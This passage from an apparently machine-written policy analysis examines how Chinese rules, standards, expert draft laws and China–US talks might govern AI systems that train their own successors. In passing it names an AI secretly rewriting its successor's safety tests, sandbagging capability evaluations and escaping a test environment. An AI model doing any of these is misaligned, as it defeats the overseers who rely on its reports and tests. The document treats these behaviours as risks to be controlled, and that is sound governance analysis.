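| Pass a comprehensive AI law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Any of the events above | Whatever the law requires | Potentially all of them |

### Changing the existing rules

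Deleting the research exclusion would achieve little by itself, because the first paragraph of Article 2 would still limit the Generative AI Measures to services offered to the public. The CAC and its partner agencies would also have to add a new kind of activity to the scope clause. They could cite the Cybersecurity Law's article on AI risk monitoring to support this change.

Autonomous successor training would be difficult to define. A rule that covered every company using AI to help develop AI would include those whose programmers only ask a chatbot to correct their code. A narrower definition could apply when an AI system chooses how to train a new model and starts the training without a person's approval. The drafters would also need new duties, since existing ones such as labelling images and handling users' complaints are irrelevant to a model with no users. The most useful would be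 filing before training starts, logging the AI system's decisions and naming a person who can stop the run.

The agencies that narrowed the rules in 2023 to help developers would have to agree to all this. Extending the ethics review list would be easier, because the industry and science ministries can do it without amending any other rule. A new entry could cover projects in which an AI system trains or approves its successor without human approval at each stage. Such projects would then need the expert review and registration that already apply to the rest of the list.

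Some of the supporting work has already started. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, and a related standards institute plan to write standards for ethics risk assessment and review procedures, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These could give committees a way to judge an AI system's control over research. The final ethics measures also bar an outside service centre from doing both the initial and expert reviews of the same project.

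The ministries would also need to remove the exception for projects subject to CAC filing, or a company that planned to release B might avoid the new check. Even then, expert review would not be a ban, because the panel could still approve the project.

### A mandatory standard

TC260 has recently become better equipped to write a standard on this subject. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to AI Safety in China. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. His laboratory knows the subject well, since some of its researchers helped write the road map for self-improving AI. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it could have to follow any standard the group produced.

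The most likely place for a rule on autonomous successor training is the mandatory standard on agent safety that China has begun drafting. The standard could bar an agent from starting a training run, or changing the tests for its successor, without a named person's approval. Engineers could build that control into the software, and an inspector could check the records afterwards. However, self-improvement is not among the priorities TC260 published for 2026, which include agent safety, safety guardrails and data protection.

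Earlier standards show that such a requirement can be dropped during drafting. An early technical document for China's generative AI security standards mentioned deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. According to AI Safety in China, the drafters removed this reference from the national standard, and it was still missing from the final version of April 2025. That version lists 31 risks, mostly about content, discrimination and people's legal rights.

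The 2025 standards are formally recommendations, but companies treat them as requirements because they have to submit the relevant documents when they register a public service. A developer that never intends to register its model would not have this reason to comply, so a recommended standard on successor training would have little force over private projects.

A standard also needs tests that inspectors can repeat. In February 2026, CAICT added deception, model self-awareness and loss of control to its safety benchmark. But AI Safety in China found that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the benchmark's risks. It was unclear when CAICT would test for all of them.

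### Computing power or capability as the trigger

Any of these instruments could include a threshold. Kwon and Casper distinguish between triggers based on what an AI system does and mechanical triggers such as computing power. A rule of the first kind could apply, for example, whenever an organisation relies on an AI system for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule targets risky uses directly, but the regulator has to trust the organisation's description of how it uses the system. Computing power is easier to verify but may be a poor measure of danger.

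A limit on the computing power used to train each model could miss a long chain of successors. Kwon and Casper illustrate the Senate bill with a system of 10²⁶ operations. If that were the threshold, a laboratory with 5,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in a 30-day training run, roughly one-nineteenth of the limit. It could train a new model every month for a year and a half without any run coming close to the limit.

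A rule could avoid this by adding up the computing used for successive models, or by counting what A uses while it does research. Kwon and Casper mention a limit on cumulative inference computing, the computing needed to run a finished model. That would fit successor training better, since an AI doing research has to run for long periods. But officials would need records from every data centre involved, including any abroad, where Chinese laboratories do some of their training.

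A capability threshold would be based on tests of what A can do, such as improving another model without human help. This is closer to the real concern, but A might recognise the test and deliberately perform badly, which TC260 has warned models can do. The company might also train A to stay just below the threshold.

Some Chinese proposals for thresholds were written for published models. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, suggest grading open-source models by their capability and how widely they might spread. The lowest of their three grades includes models with restricted distribution, according to AI Safety in China's summary. If regulators applied the same scale to private models, a very capable model could get the lowest grade because nobody outside the company had it.

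### What the expert drafts of an AI law contain

Only a comprehensive law could clearly cover companies, civilian state laboratories and the armed forces together. It could also create criminal offences and larger penalties. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have proposed such a law, and the two older groups have begun to pay more attention to extreme risks. None of their proposals is an official draft.

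Scholars led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) released version 2.0 of their Model Law in April 2024 and version 3.0 in March 2025. Both versions included licensing for high-risk applications. Version 3.0 also required public bodies that research, provide or use AI to set up ethics reviews, according to AI Safety in China. It added protection for whistleblowers who report serious dangers or distorted security assessments. An engineer who saw A rewriting B's safety tests could use that protection, and might be the only person outside management who knew about the rewriting.

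In spring 2026 the group published an overview of ten changes planned for version 4.0, but not the full text. Under one change, developers of foundation models should monitor and prevent "extreme safety risks", including catastrophes caused by loss of control, throughout a model's life. Another extends these duties to agents. These changes would cover the period before release much better than the Generative AI Measures do, but a duty to manage a risk might still allow autonomous successor training if the developer considered its safeguards adequate.

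The group at the China University of Political Science and Law published its own draft in 2024. In a spring 2026 article, it argued that AI risks were shifting from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". It called for safety standards, warning systems, accountability for extreme risks and oversight of the full life cycle. AI Safety in China notes that the two groups increasingly share members and ideas, so their proposals may converge.

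Scholars at Nanjing University took a different approach in their AI Basic Law, released in April 2026. It is 13 pages and leaves most details to later rules. It sets separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users, and limits the state's own use of AI. Its list of high-risk activities includes some that involve automated decision-making and might cause systemic risk. An AI system that decides how to train its successor could fit that description, although the draft seems meant mainly for uses such as courts, hiring and medical care.

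AI Safety in China's accounts of these proposals mention no rule on military AI or on AI systems that train other AI systems. Legislators could build on the scholars' language on extreme risks, but they would have to write the most important parts themselves.

### Where official legislation stands

Official work on an AI law is less advanced than the scholars' work. As of November 2026, AI legislation was still a preparatory project in the legislature's annual plan, and the government had promised to speed it up but had not published a draft. The Standing Committee adopted several laws at its session that month, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, but Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists no AI statute among them. The Committee also ratified an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, so it acted on international AI governance before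 passing a general AI law at home.

Some influential people in China do not want a general AI law yet. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were not ripe, or that a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. In an interview reprinted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University supported sector-specific rules first and expected a comprehensive law once conditions allowed. They also suggested that China could eventually move its rules on algorithm registration and security assessments into higher-ranking legislation, which would make them easier to enforce.

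Zhang Linghan, who led the 2024 draft from the China University of Political Science and Law, described a similar strategy in 2025. According to AI Safety in China, she thought the "AI Law" disappearing from that year's plans showed a change of approach, not a loss of interest. For example, she suggested adding rules on assisted driving to the Road Traffic Safety Law. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that in August 2026 legislators reviewed a draft of that law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles.

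This approach works well for cars, which already have their own law and ministry, but AI research has neither. The closest statute is probably the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which the ethics measures already cite. The legislature could add a chapter on AI research to that law without waiting for a comprehensive AI law, though there is no sign that it plans to.

### The argument that limits elsewhere are pointless

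Some opponents of AI regulation in the United States argue that safety rules would only help China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". He is a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, and he cites politicians and companies that have used competition with China as a reason to avoid restrictions. Applied to successor training, the argument has roughly four premises:

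- China does not limit successor training.
- Chinese laboratories would continue with it if laboratories elsewhere stopped.
- A country that stopped alone would lose an important lead without becoming safer.
- China would not agree to a limit of its own.

The research exclusion partly supports the first premise. No known Chinese rule forbids an AI system from training its successor, and a company may not have to tell the government about such training. But the California and New York laws do not forbid it either, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. If the lack of a Chinese ban made American limits pointless, a Chinese official could make the same argument against limits in China.

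Chinese law permits successor training, but a laboratory also needs the chips, the skill and a reason to attempt it, so the law alone is weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories would do. Z.ai's plans suggest that at least some Chinese companies would continue if American companies stopped. It is unclear how quickly they would succeed, but by mid-2026 independent assessments put the leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*.

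Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. His opponents could reply that even a short pause could end a lead of only a few months. Their reply would be stronger if each new model made the next one arrive sooner, because a small lead might then grow. But people would also have the least time to notice a mistake in that situation.

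Abiri also says that well-designed rules often help innovation, but much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation and may not carry over well to AI. The cost would depend heavily on the rule. Requiring a person to read A's plan and approve each training run would add little to the cost of a run that lasts weeks. A complete ban on automated experiments would cost much more, and the argument from competition is more persuasive against a ban than against an approval requirement.

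A country could gain some safety by acting alone. An American laboratory that lost control of a model could harm people whether or not Chinese laboratories had taken the same risk. American laboratories also seem closer to successor training, so rules for them might delay the first dangerous attempt. But a country's own rule would not protect it from an accident elsewhere, which is the strongest part of the competitiveness argument.

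The legal gap also gives other governments a reason to distrust a mutual limit. They could not rely on current Chinese law to stop a private training project, or even to reveal it. Before accepting a limit, they would reasonably want inspections, computing records or some other evidence. This is a reason to negotiate about verification, though some limits adopted before such an agreement may still be useful.

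### Whether China would refuse a limit

A government may lack a rule because it rejected the idea, has not finished a draft, or did not expect the problem. The officials who drafted the Generative AI Measures were mainly concerned with online content and the needs of developers. Their 2023 decision to exclude research is weak evidence of how China would respond to a proposal specifically about AI systems that train their successors.

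Chinese leaders have often said that people must remain in control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of these statements. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. In 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments. He also called for testing throughout AI's life cycle, presumably including before release.

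These statements are compatible with a rule on successor training, but none proposes one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which collected them, advocates government restrictions on advanced AI, so its collection emphasises evidence that China would cooperate.

At talks in Switzerland in 2024, however, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four participants cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

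In September 2026, Beijing reacted similarly to American calls for a slowdown. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all spoken in favour of moderating development of the most advanced AI. As CNA reported, a China Daily editorial called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering".

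This criticism makes it unlikely that China would join a slowdown designed by American companies. But much of the criticism was about who would write the rules. China Daily objected to a global safety framework that excluded China, and Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Those objections are compatible with a framework that China helped write, or with a Chinese rule that officials could present as their own.

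Cai Cuihong of Fudan University drew much the same distinction in May 2026. She supported cooperation on loss of control of autonomous systems and on incident reporting, but said that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". AI Safety in China reported her view, which is not official policy, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

China has already accepted one limit on AI in talks with the United States. In November 2024, months after the failed meeting in Switzerland, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a much easier agreement than one on successor training would be, because neither country gave up a product or research programme that its companies wanted. But it does show that China doesn't always stick to a dismissive first response.

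### The China–US dialogue

During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to restart formal talks on AI. In September they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting would take place by November.

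On 10 or 11 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to use the talks to share good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gave a similar account and added that Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

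A rule that required testing only before release would leave internal use uncovered, as the Generative AI Measures do. To address that risk, negotiators would have to discuss requiring human approval of each successor or testing before internal use.

Later that month, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after their meeting contained this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement also seems to be about commanders' decisions, so it might not stop a military laboratory from letting one model train another. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen around the same time, Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, but that people had to be careful with it. The United States, like China, might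 therefore resist a binding limit in the talks.

The incident channel could be more useful for successor training than the exchange on testing, because an AI system can cause an incident before its release. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said each government would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. China's rule could cover an unreleased model that broke out of its test environment or started a training run without permission. Companies would then have to tell the government about some internal projects, even if it had not yet decided whether to limit them.
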